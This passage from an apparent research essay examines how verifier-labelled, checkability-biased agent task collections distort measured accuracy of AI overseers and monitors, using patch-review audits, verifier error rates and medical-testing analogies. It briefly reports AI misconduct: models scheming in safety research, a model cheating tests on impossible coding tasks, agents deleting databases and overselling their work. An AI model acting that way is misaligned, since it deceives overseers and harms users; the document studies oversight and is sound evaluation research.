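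Work that is either easy to check or familiar to programmers, but not both, would be more informative. Bookkeeping is checkable but unfamiliar to most programmers, while judging whether a program's design will be easy to maintain is familiar but hard to check. If checkability is the main cause, collections should have plenty of bookkeeping and little design review relative to what users ask for. If developers mainly build for themselves, the opposite should be true.

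A fuller comparison would separate the mix of domains from the mix of tasks within each domain. Let w_d be the share of domain d in real work and v_d its share in the collection. Let q_d and p_d be the shares of uncheckable tasks within that domain, in real work and in the collection respectively. With q and p as the overall shares, as before,

q − p = Σ (w_d − v_d) q_d + Σ v_d (q_d − p_d).

The left-hand sum is the part of the gap that comes from choosing the wrong domains, and any of the causes could produce it. The right-hand sum is the shortage of uncheckable tasks within the domains the collection covers, which the size of the software market can't easily explain.

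In an invented example, software is 30% of real work and 80% of a generated collection. Uncheckable tasks make up 30% of real software work but only 10% of the collection's software tasks. In other domains, they make up 60% of real work and 20% of the collection's tasks. Overall, 51% of real work is uncheckable, compared with 12% of the collection. Of that 39-point gap, 15 points come from the different mix of domains and 24 from the lower share of uncheckable tasks within each domain. Correcting only the mix of domains would leave most of the gap.

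Wang and colleagues' data give an estimate of v_d for benchmarks in general, and the usage studies give rough values of w_d, but neither gives q_d or p_d. Estimating those would require labeling real requests and generated tasks by the same rules for checkability, and it isn't clear that anyone has done this. Without those labels, we can't tell whether checkability accounts for a small or large share of the mismatch.

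One possible source of real requests is *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks reconstructed from real user sessions. Its human reviewers kept a task if, among other things, it preserved the intent and scope of the original request, an agent could solve it from the files provided, and it raised no unresolved privacy or security problem. These rules don't require that a program can check the result. Annotators could label its office tasks alongside a pipeline's office tasks without knowing the source of each. The comparison would be imperfect because the privacy rule may exclude some legal and medical work, and the solvability rule excludes anything that depends on a colleague's reply.

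A more direct test would be to run one pipeline twice on the same applications with the same model, asking for verifiable tasks in one run and for any tasks users might want in the other. Any difference in the proposed tasks would be due to the request for verifiability, because the developers, data and market would be the same. The test needs no data on real users and seems inexpensive to run, but it would measure the effect only at the proposal stage.

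### Does oversight matter most on the missing tasks?

How much a shortage of fuzzy tasks matters depends on whether dangerous failures happen on such tasks. The best argument that they do comes from Bowkis and colleagues, who consider what would happen if AI agents took over the research meant to make their successors safe. The agents would ultimately produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Producing this assessment involves at least two tasks that are fuzzy and hard to supervise.

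One task is judging what the evidence shows about a model's safety. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to see what happens, so researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests, or experiments on models they have deliberately made to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how much they can conclude from the results about the model that will be deployed.

The other is combining pieces of evidence that share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Start with even odds that the model is scheming, and let each reassuring result be twice as likely if it isn't. If the ten results are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that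 the shared theory is wrong, in which case the results would look equally reassuring either way. The probability of scheming is then

(0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 9%.

Every paper could be correct on its own terms while the combined estimate is too low by a factor of about 90.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to go unnoticed for two reasons. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a bad judgment, but here that might happen only after a dangerous model is in use.

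This is a good argument about safety research, but that is a small part of what agents do, and the argument doesn't show that fuzzy tasks are dangerous in general. For ordinary use, data from Shao and colleagues give some support to the broader claim. They rated 56% of assessable conversations as consequential or high-stakes. Legal and financial guidance, which benchmarks barely cover, ranked at the top, and software ranked in the middle. But users also wrote more precise requests as the stakes rose, scoring about 21% higher on the precision scale in high-stakes conversations than in the most trivial ones. The most serious work may therefore be less vague than the average request, though a contract can be hard to judge even when the request for it is precise.

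The main counterargument is that some grave harms are matters of plain fact. For example, a log can record whether an agent entered a system without permission. Stein cites mistakes by agents in real use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Anthropic's riskiest groups of tool calls include planting code that steals access keys, retrieving medical records and deploying fixes to live web applications. These also tend to leave traces that a program could find, although Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls were tests. Only 0.8% of all the calls looked irreversible. Bowkis and colleagues themselves cite misconduct on crisp tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks.

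Generated collections may lack even crisp harms. A verifier for a spreadsheet task checks the spreadsheet, so it would pass a run in which the agent also deleted a folder of photographs. A sandbox with invented files may contain nothing worth stealing or destroying. Fuzziness doesn't cause these gaps, and a pipeline could fill them by adding valuable things to the environment and checking for damage to them.

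The strength of this objection depends on the overseer's purpose. A program that reads the logs may be enough to find out afterwards whether an agent broke into a system, and people or model judges matter more for work that no program can assess. But an overseer meant to stop the agent beforehand has to work out from a few ordinary-looking steps where the run is heading and whether the user would have allowed it. That can take a good deal of judgment even when nobody would dispute the eventual harm.

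## How often is the program's verdict on a task wrong?

Checkability bias can also occur within a single task that the pipeline keeps. The pipeline tests only the parts of the task that code can check, but its verdict applies to the whole run. For example, a spreadsheet verifier can pass a run in which the agent also deleted a folder of photographs. An experimenter who uses that verdict as the reference label is treating everything outside the checks as satisfactory.

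Verdicts can be wrong in two ways. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, uses "false positive" for an incorrect solution that passes the tests and "false negative" for a correct one that fails. A false positive may arise because the tests cover too little or because the agent exploited a leak, for instance by finding the original fix online. The paper's pipeline builds tasks from past code changes and accepts a set of tests if they fail on the code before the original fix and pass on the code after it. This is a sensible minimum, but it only shows that the tests distinguish one bad version from one good version. They might still pass a half-finished fix or fail a correct fix written differently.

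### Patches that pass the tests

Having programmers review an agent's code can show how much the tests missed. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compares test results with human review on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and 38% of its runs passed every test the original programmer had written. METR's researchers reviewed 15 runs by hand, at most one per issue, and judged that none was ready to merge as it stood.

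These two results are easy to misread together, because only 4 of the 15 reviewed runs had passed the tests. All four of those patches were judged unusable, but if half of all passing patches were mergeable, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in 16.

One of the four passing patches was rejected for getting the core functionality wrong, which the tests should have caught. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable. Both projects are mature and have strict standards, so a smaller project might have accepted more. METR had also picked only issues whose original fix came with tests, and it suspects that such issues are more clearly scoped than most. The study therefore probably understates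 how unreliable tests would be for programming work in general.

In March 2026 METR published a larger comparison, this time with actual maintainers. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for fairness. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

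METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only about 68%. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates of AI patches by 0.68, so that 34% would count as 50%. This adjustment narrowed the gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to about 24, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concludes that roughly half of the patches that pass the tests would not be merged, even allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

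The adjustment could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad patch, and if they sometimes do, the true gap is larger. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of the projects. That would have raised the 68% and made the AI patches look worse by comparison.

A more basic objection is that a rejected patch may still fix the bug. The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. If a patch doesn't resolve the issue, tests that pass it are wrong about the very thing they are meant to check. But if a patch is correct and only badly written, the tests may be right about its behavior, and a user who only wants the bug fixed might not care about the code's quality. However, maintainers' strictness about minor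 details doesn't explain most of the gap. METR also counted a patch as good if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The AI patches' scores were still roughly half of what the tests gave them.

The tests on this benchmark seem to rarely reject valid work. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found wrongly rejected work for only one issue.

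People wrote the issues and tests in both studies, so the results apply to automatically generated tasks only by analogy. METR took the smaller study's issues directly from the two projects and the larger study's from an existing benchmark. The agents are also old, with the five models in the larger study dating from between mid-2024 and late 2025. Each had a single attempt with no feedback from a reviewer, and METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Human-written tests aren't always this dependable either. OpenAI audited a later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, July 2026). Some tests required details the task hadn't stated, and others checked too little.

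### Verifiers that a pipeline wrote

Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, describe a pipeline that produced more than 24,000 desktop tasks, each with a generated verifier. One model proposes a task and writes its verifier, a second reviews both on paper, and a third carries out actions in the live environment to see whether the verifier responds correctly. To audit the results, Lv and colleagues sampled 160 runs, ten for each of 16 kinds of software, and asked experts to judge each run from its trajectory and final state. The verifiers agreed with the experts on 82.5% of the runs. The published percentages imply these counts:

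| | Verifier passed | Verifier failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts judged the run successful | 100 | 17 | 117 |
| Experts judged the run unsuccessful | 11 | 32 | 43 |
| Total | 111 | 49 | 160 |

About a tenth of the verifiers' pass verdicts were wrong, as were about a third of their fail verdicts. The overall agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the runs were successful. A program that passed every run would have agreed with the experts on 73% of them. On the 100 runs in everyday desktop software, it would have agreed on 82%, compared with the verifiers' 78%. The verifiers passed half of the 18 desktop runs that the experts judged unsuccessful. Agreement was 90% on the other 60 runs, which used scientific software. These samples are small, but they suggest that an experimenter shouldn't rely on labels like these to tell whether an overseer catches bad runs.

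Wei and colleagues tried to repair such errors in OpenComputer before using its verifiers. They had an agent attempt 450 fairly simple tasks, then compared the verifier's verdict on each criterion with that of a model that had inspected the trajectory and the final state. The two disagreed on at least one criterion in 159 runs. They attributed the disagreement to the verifier in 76 of these, or 17% of all runs. Their software then rewrote the checking code and reran it on the same saved state, up to three times. This fixed 68 of the 76 cases, 47 of them on the first attempt.

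One of the errors involved darktable, a photo editor. The agent had to import three images, tag them and give them star ratings. It did all of this, but the verifier reported that the tag didn't exist. The verifier's code looked for tags in one database file, but the current version of darktable keeps them in another. The query crashed, and the verifier counted the crash as a failed check.

The repairs raised the verifiers' agreement with human annotators from 85% to 94% on the 120 runs that Wei and colleagues also used to test a model judge. This improvement mostly concerns whether the checks work, not whether they are sufficient. The annotators judged each item on the same checklist the verifier used, so their judgments wouldn't reveal a requirement missing from it. Similarly, the repair procedure starts from disagreements between a model and a program, so it can't find an error that both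 make. Lv and colleagues' experts judged whether the run as a whole had succeeded, which may partly explain their lower agreement figure.

Some verifiers return no verdict at all. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, studied how well coding agents write verifiers when they have only the task and its starting environment, with no reference solution. A finished verifier may return a pass or a fail, but it may also crash, and sometimes the agent never delivers one. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with a benchmark's official verdicts by Cohen's kappa,

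κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of verdicts on which the two sides actually agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. They counted every missing verdict as an error.

On Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, seven ordinary coding agents running the same model had kappas between −0.04 and 0.39. Veritas, which adds written guidance on evidence and strictness, scored 0.47 on those tasks and 0.79 on customer-service conversations. For comparison, the counts from the ScaleCUA audit give a kappa of about 0.57. But that audit covered ordinary agent runs, while most of Zhang and colleagues' examples were reference solutions, empty runs or solutions they had deliberately damaged.

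Missing verdicts explain much of the difference between the agents. When verifiers from the agent pi returned a verdict, their kappa was 0.67, the best of any on Terminal-Bench. But they returned no verdict on 67 of the 189 solutions, and counting those as errors lowered kappa to 0.05. An experimenter who dropped such runs would have labels that look clean, but a smaller and easier collection. Zhang and colleagues found that missing verdicts were most common on the benchmark with the heaviest software environments, so the dropped runs wouldn't be a random sample.

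The verifiers that Veritas delivered for Terminal-Bench erred mostly by being too strict. They accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, but they correctly rejected 97% of the runs in which the agent did nothing and 89% of the damaged solutions. Official verifiers tended to be too lenient. Zhang and colleagues took the correct patches for 106 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark and removed one block of changes at a time. On 36 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks. In another benchmark, a verifier for a data-processing task compared five totals without checking which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

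The same difficulty can make one verifier too strict and another too lenient. On one Terminal-Bench task, the verifier's author couldn't compute the right answer from the available data. The Veritas verifier checked only the answer's form, so it accepted the reference solution but would presumably also have accepted a wrong answer in the right format. Two other coding agents guessed an exact answer, and their verifiers rejected the reference solution.

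When a requirement leaves no evidence, Veritas requires the agent to declare it unchecked instead of inventing a criterion. In an earlier version, agents often recognized that a promise made in conversation leaves no record in a database. Such declarations could be very useful to someone scoring overseers, because they list what the label doesn't cover. However, they don't supply the missing checks, and the final verdict is still a pass or a fail.

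### When the standard is wrong too

All of these error rates are measured against a more trusted judgment, which can also be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a re-examination of 30 runs from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with human verdicts. The original annotators had marked all 30 as successful, but an expert judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

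Stricter tests can't safely replace human review. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an audit of 2,821 cases in which a model's code passed the tests used in training but failed a stricter set. The code was actually wrong in only 48% of cases (confidence interval 36% to 60%). The other failures had causes such as defects in the stricter tests, inputs that the task had ruled out, and timeouts. Treating the stricter tests as correct would have roughly doubled the count of false positives.

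No single error rate applies to all generated tasks. Audits by Lv and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues found that verifiers written by pipelines disagreed with people about 6% to 18% of the time. METR's figure is much higher, at about half, because it covers only patches that had passed the tests and because the maintainers judged things the tests didn't address. A similar audit of generated office tasks, asking professionals whether they would accept the finished document, might well find a gap of that size, but this is a guess.

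### What wrong labels do to an overseer's score

Let a be the overseer's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong. On a pass-or-fail judgment, the overseer matches the label when both are right or when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With a = 0.90 and e = 0.10, this gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. An overseer who is wrong 10% of the time therefore appears to be wrong 18% of the time. A perfect overseer would score only 0.90. Differences between overseers are also multiplied by 1 − 2e, or 0.8, so a true lead of ten points is measured as eight.

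An experimenter who knows e can correct for this with a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e). In practice, e is estimated from an audit, and audits are small. Lv and colleagues found 28 errors in 160 runs, which gives an estimate of 17.5% with a rough 95% interval from 12% to 23%. If an overseer scored 76% against such labels, the corrected accuracy would be 90% at the central estimate and would range from 84% to 98% across the interval.

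Overall accuracy also hides how the errors fall. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noise in verifiers, uses separate rates for the two directions:

ρ⁺ = P(pass | the run is bad) and ρ⁻ = P(fail | the run is good).

In the ScaleCUA audit, the verifier passed 11 of 43 bad runs (ρ⁺ = 26%) and failed 17 of 117 good runs (ρ⁻ = 15%). Suppose an overseer judges those 160 runs and is right 90% of the time on good and bad runs alike, independently of the verifier. Of the 49 runs labeled as failures, the overseer rejects about 29 of the 32 that are bad and about 2 of the 17 that are good. It therefore appears to catch about 31 of 49 failures, or 62%, when its true rate is 90%. This catch rate is the most important number in the experiment for anyone who wants an overseer to catch bad runs, and the labels distort it more than they distort overall accuracy.

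If the errors are independent, the better overseer still gets the higher score, but without independence the worse one can. Suppose 100 patches pass their tests, and so have the label "pass", but maintainers would reject half of them, as in METR's larger study after the adjustment. One overseer checks only whether the code does what the tests require, and accepts all 100. Another judges exactly as the maintainers would, and accepts 50. The first overseer scores 100% against the tests and the second 50%, but these scores are reversed when measured against the maintainers' judgments.

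Adding failed patches narrows the gap between the two overseers but doesn't change their ranking. With 100 more patches that fail the tests, deserve to fail, and are easy for both overseers to reject, the careless overseer still scores 100% and the careful one now scores 75%. The careless overseer's true accuracy is 75%, and the careful one's is 100%.

A more general formula covers both situations. Let c be the share of runs on which the overseer and the label are both wrong. Then

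m = a − e + 2c.

The measured accuracy is too high whenever c is more than half of e, meaning the overseer makes the same mistake as the program on more than half of the wrongly labeled runs. Wrong labels can therefore raise or lower an overseer's measured accuracy, and e alone doesn't determine which.

Several common designs probably increase c. A model judge that works from the verifier's checklist will tend to miss whatever the checklist omits, and a person who decides by running the project's tests may miss the same things. If the same model wrote the task, the verifier and the judge's instructions, all three may reflect the same idea of what the user wanted.

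To find out how often the verdict is wrong, the experimenter has to send experts a random sample of the runs on which the overseer and the label agree, in addition to the runs on which they disagree. The experts should judge whether the work is acceptable without seeing the verifier's list of checks. Reviewing only the disagreements isn't enough, because the careless overseer in the example never disagrees with the tests and so would leave nothing to review.

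## What can accuracy on checkable tasks tell us about accuracy on fuzzy ones?

Even if every reference label is correct, an overseer's score on a generated collection can be a poor estimate of its accuracy on real work. The earlier formula for this error uses p and q, the shares of uncheckable tasks in the collection and in the real work, and a and b, the overseer's accuracy on checkable and uncheckable tasks:

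measured − true = (q − p)(a − b).

Suppose fuzzy tasks make up 2% of the collection but 50% of the real work, and the overseer is right on 90% of checkable tasks and 65% of fuzzy ones. This example treats all uncheckable tasks as fuzzy, ignoring exceptions such as proofs in prose. The overseer's measured accuracy on the collection is 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.65 = 0.895. Its accuracy on the real work is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.65 = 0.775, so the collection overstates it by 12 percentage points.

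Whether the error is an overstatement or an understatement depends on the sign of a − b, which can differ between overseers and which an experimenter can't determine from checkable tasks alone. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on pairs of answers from two benchmarks. In JudgeBench the right choice is the objectively correct answer, while in MT-Bench it is the one that human experts preferred. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly on 96% of JudgeBench pairs and 85% of MT-Bench pairs, while Llama 3.3 70B did so on 66% and 84%. Seven judges scored higher on JudgeBench and 14 scored higher on MT-Bench. If half of the real work resembled JudgeBench and half resembled MT-Bench, the JudgeBench score alone would overstate Gemini's accuracy by about 6 points and understate Llama's by about 9. These results are a poor guide to the size of a − b for agents,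 because the judges compared pairs of answers instead of agent runs and the benchmarks may also differ in difficulty.

The gap can also be very large. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for correctness and length. Four reward models, which score responses for use in training, picked the text that annotators preferred only 52.7% of the time on average. The paper compares this with 95% for reward models on a benchmark of more objective tasks. The average may be slightly off, because two of the four models have almost identical English results, which looks like a copying error. Three reward models that reason in writing before scoring did better, but the paper's headline figure of 81.8% for this type is the best model's result on English pairs. The other two got 57% and 63%.

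Part of a gap like this may come from disagreement among people. If two experts agree on 80% of fuzzy runs, an overseer as good as an expert will match one expert's labels about 80% of the time. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) had annotators re-examine 50 pairs of chatbot answers to subjective requests. The annotators found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases, although users had named a winner in 79% of the full data. A low b on such pairs may not mean the overseer is judging badly.

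The formula also assumes that the overseer does equally well on the checkable tasks in the collection and on those in real work. Call these accuracies a_C and a_W. For a collection with no fuzzy tasks,

measured − true = q(a_W − b) + (a_C − a_W).

If a_C is 0.90, a_W is 0.85, b is 0.65 and q is 0.50, the overstatement is 15 points, of which 5 come from the gap between a_C and a_W and not from fuzzy tasks. Ryan Greenblatt has the impression that agents oversell their work more on larger and harder tasks. If he's right, that would be one reason for a_C to exceed a_W.

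### Why reweighting doesn't help

Pollsters who have too few young respondents give each one more weight. An experimenter could do the same with fuzzy tasks by counting each one q/p times, which is 25 times in the example above. In a collection of 1,000 tasks, the estimate for half of the real work would then depend on 20 tasks. That estimate would have a margin of error of about 21 points, which adds about 10 points of uncertainty to the overall accuracy. The method also assumes that the 20 tasks resemble the ones the pipeline left out, which is doubtful because the 20 passed its filters.

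If p is zero, the weight q/p is undefined and there are no observed items to apply it to. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gives the two standard conditions for correcting an incomplete sample. Every kind of item must have some chance of being observed, and among items with the same recorded features, whether a label is missing must not depend on what the label would have been. When these conditions fail, no method can guarantee an unbiased estimate without more assumptions or information.

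*Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) provides a real example of a collection with p = 0. It presents a protocol for building agent tasks, and a program can check the outputs of all fifteen tasks in its calibration batch. The protocol also allows free-form work graded with a rubric, but none of the reported results use that option.

Weighting tasks by another feature, such as occupation, only hides the problem. If an experimenter gives legal tasks more weight because they are rare in the collection, but the only legal tasks are about filing deadlines, these would stand in for legal advice. The estimate would then be right only if the overseer judged both equally well.

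### The bounds that remain

Without information about b, all we know is that it lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

(1 − q)a ≤ true accuracy ≤ (1 − q)a + q.

With q = 0.50 and a = 0.90, true accuracy is between 0.45 and 0.95. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this way of handling missing data to work Charles Manski published in 1989, and notes that the width of the range equals the share of data that is missing.

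True accuracy can be at most q(1 − a) above the measured score a, here 5 points, but as much as qa below it, here 45 points. The better an overseer does on checkable tasks, the more its measured score can overstate its true accuracy and the less it can understate it.

Extra assumptions narrow the range. The table sets a to 0.90 and assumes it is the same in the collection and in the real work.

| Fuzzy share of real work (q) | No assumption about b | b is at least 0.50 | b is between 0.50 and 0.90 |
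|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.855 to 0.905 | 0.88 to 0.905 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.72 to 0.92 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.18 to 0.98 | 0.58 to 0.98 | 0.58 to 0.90 |

Either assumption could be wrong. An overseer can do worse than a coin toss if most of the runs it reviews are failures that look good, and Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to produce such failures. The assumption that b never exceeds a would have been wrong for Llama on Norman and colleagues' benchmarks.

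Such bounds are most useful when little of the work is fuzzy. When 5% is fuzzy, the range is only five points wide, and a study with a few hundred runs would have a sampling error of similar size. An experimenter who can show that q is small therefore doesn't need to know much about b. When half of the work is fuzzy, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried them on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up because they were too wide.

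Worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about b, also have the advantage of resting on the data alone, while a very tight range may be a sign that one of the assumptions behind it is false (*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, 2020). *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes using language models' evaluations to narrow the bounds, even if the evaluations are noisy or biased. This still requires assumptions about how the evaluations relate to the truth, and those assumptions would be hard to defend if the overseer were itself a language model with similar blind spots.

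### Two problems from medical testing

Medical researchers also have to measure a test's accuracy when they can't verify every case. For example, doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose prostate-specific antigen (PSA) result is above some threshold, so nobody knows how many men below it have cancer. The error this causes in estimates of the test's accuracy is called verification bias, and in 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it that researchers still use.

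Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 runs, rejecting 200 and accepting 800. Experts check 100 of the rejected runs and find that 80 are bad, then check 40 of the accepted runs and find that 2 are bad. Among the checked runs, the overseer caught 80 of 82 failures, or 98%. But the experts checked half of the rejected runs and only a twentieth of the accepted ones. The correction applies the observed rates to all the runs, which gives 160 bad runs among the 200 rejected and 40 among the 800 accepted. The overseer therefore caught 160 of 200 failures, or 80%. Its false alarm rate, the share of good runs it rejected, falls from 34% to 5%.

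The corrected numbers depend heavily on the two bad runs the experts found among the accepted ones. If they had found one, the estimated catch rate would have been 89%, and if they had found three, it would have been 73%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, finds these methods inadequate when the test misses few patients with the disease.

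Some studies of model judges would suit this correction. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked three model judges against a human on ten runs each: four that the judge had flagged, three that it had cleared and three borderline ones. With a separate rate for each group, the correction could turn such a sample into an estimate for all runs. But ten runs are too few for that, and the paper presents its check only as a way to detect large errors.

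The correction works only if the decision to verify depends solely on the overseer's verdict, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Checkability bias violates this condition. Suppose half of the 800 accepted runs were on fuzzy tasks and the experimenter could get labels only for the checkable half. The correction would apply the 5% failure rate of the checkable runs to the fuzzy ones. If 30% of the fuzzy runs were bad, the overseer would have missed 140 failures instead of 40, and its catch rate would be 53% instead of 80%. In most generated collections, the pipeline removes the fuzzy tasks before any agent attempts them, so the overseer has no verdicts on them to correct.

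De Groot and colleagues say that no one can test from the available data whether verification depended on something unrecorded. When the best reference test is impossible for a whole subgroup, they advise using another for that subgroup and reporting its results separately. One of their examples is a study of a test for elbow fractures. The plan was to X-ray patients who tested positive and telephone the rest a week or so later, recalling only those with symptoms. But 181 patients who tested negative were X-rayed against the protocol. De Groot and colleagues used these patients to correct the published results, and found that the test ruled out fractures less reliably than reported, below the desired 97%. Researchers could similarly use a few expert-labeled fuzzy runs to correct an estimate of an overseer's accuracy.

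Spectrum bias is the closer analogy. Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in 1978 that a test can look more accurate than it is if a study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. They thought this helped explain why two promising tests had later disappointed doctors, including one for the carcinoembryonic antigen. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* says the bias typically comes from recruiting people whose true status is more clear-cut than in practice. A pipeline does something close to this when it selects checkable tasks.

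*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the effect with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from its orthopedic clinic. The test detects 97% of infections and clears 97% of the controls. In a study of the general population, it detects 72% and clears 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with symptoms are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection according to the first study and a 50% chance according to the second. The hospital study's figures are higher because it includes few people close to the diagnostic threshold, where the test makes most of its mistakes.

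The mathematics is the same as for overseers. *The effect of validation group bias on screening tests* (1985) shows that the bias in tests for heart disease depends on the share of people with symptoms, which corresponds to q − p, and on how well the test works with and without symptoms, which corresponds to a − b.

Still, the analogy doesn't prove that fuzzy tasks lower an overseer's accuracy. Test accuracy varied significantly with how common the disease was in only about a third of the 23 meta-analyses covered by a review that Usher-Smith and colleagues cite. A crisp task can also produce a run that is hard to judge, such as the spreadsheet with two words in one cell. And experts with all the evidence might still disagree about a fuzzy run, whereas a better test could find the true blood sugar level of a patient near the threshold for diabetes.

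Epidemiologists can measure this effect by calculating a test's accuracy with and without the unclear cases. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* took a random sample of the population, removed the 241 people with intermediate antibody levels, and recalculated the tests' accuracy on the 615 clear-cut cases. Anyone with expert labels for both crisp and fuzzy agent tasks could score each overseer with and without the fuzzy tasks in the same way.

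### Does failure on crisp tasks imply failure on fuzzy ones?

Even if a good score on crisp tasks proves little about fuzzy ones, a bad score might still rule out an overseer. This requires the overseer to be no more accurate on fuzzy tasks than on crisp ones, or at least that whatever causes its failures on crisp tasks is also present in fuzzy ones.

Suppose an overseer that works from screenshots correctly judges 60% of spreadsheet runs and 85% of diagram runs. If the real work is split evenly between the two, its accuracy on that work is 72.5%, and rejecting it because of its spreadsheet accuracy could be a mistake.

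The cause of a judge's failures on checkable tasks affects whether it will also fail on fuzzy ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that language models find logical and mathematical answers easier to verify than answers that depend on recalling facts, though both kinds have definite answers. A judge that fails because it doesn't know the facts might do well on a fuzzy task that doesn't require them. The paper also found that models tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own reasoning. This weakness seems likely to carry over to fuzzy tasks.

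A low score on crisp tasks limits overall accuracy, however well the overseer does on fuzzy ones. With a = 0.60 and q = 0.50, overall accuracy can't exceed 0.80, which would be enough to reject an overseer for a job that requires 0.90.

### Does the ranking of overseers carry over?

Researchers often care less about an overseer's exact accuracy than about which overseer is better. The ranking on crisp tasks also holds for crisp and fuzzy tasks combined if overseers that do better on crisp tasks also do better on fuzzy ones, or if their leads on crisp tasks are large enough to outweigh any deficits on fuzzy ones.

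Suppose overseer A scores 95% on crisp tasks and 60% on fuzzy ones, while overseer B scores 88% and 75%. A is seven points more accurate on crisp tasks alone, but when half the tasks are fuzzy, B is more accurate, at 81.5% to A's 77.5%.

If nothing is known about b, A is certain to be better overall only if

a_A − a_B > q/(1 − q).

If 5% of the work is fuzzy, A needs a lead of just over five points. If 20% is fuzzy, it needs a lead of 25 points, and if 50% is fuzzy, no lead is large enough.

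Judges' rankings seem to carry over partly from one benchmark to another. In Norman and colleagues' results, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks they used. Their published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.5 between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Some of the differences in rank are probably noise, because neighboring judges on MT-Bench are only 0.6 points apart on average.

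Jia and colleagues compared seven reward models on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness, and on subjective preferences. The top three on RewardBench 2 were also the top three on subjective preferences, but the last-place model moved up to fourth. The rank correlation is about 0.7, though with only seven models it could easily have been quite different.

Some evidence also supports using benchmarks to choose between models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. The link is less simple when developers use the reward model for training, because the results then also depend on whether the reward model and the model being trained have the same lineage. A ranking on crisp tasks is probably a reasonable first guess at the ranking on fuzzy ones, especially for telling very weak overseers from very strong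 ones, but it's a bad way to choose between two good overseers.

### Do gains from an oversight method carry over?

Much research on oversight tests a method, such as giving the overseer a critic, instead of comparing overseers. If the method changes accuracy by Δa on crisp tasks and Δb on fuzzy ones, it changes overall accuracy by

(1 − q)Δa + qΔb.

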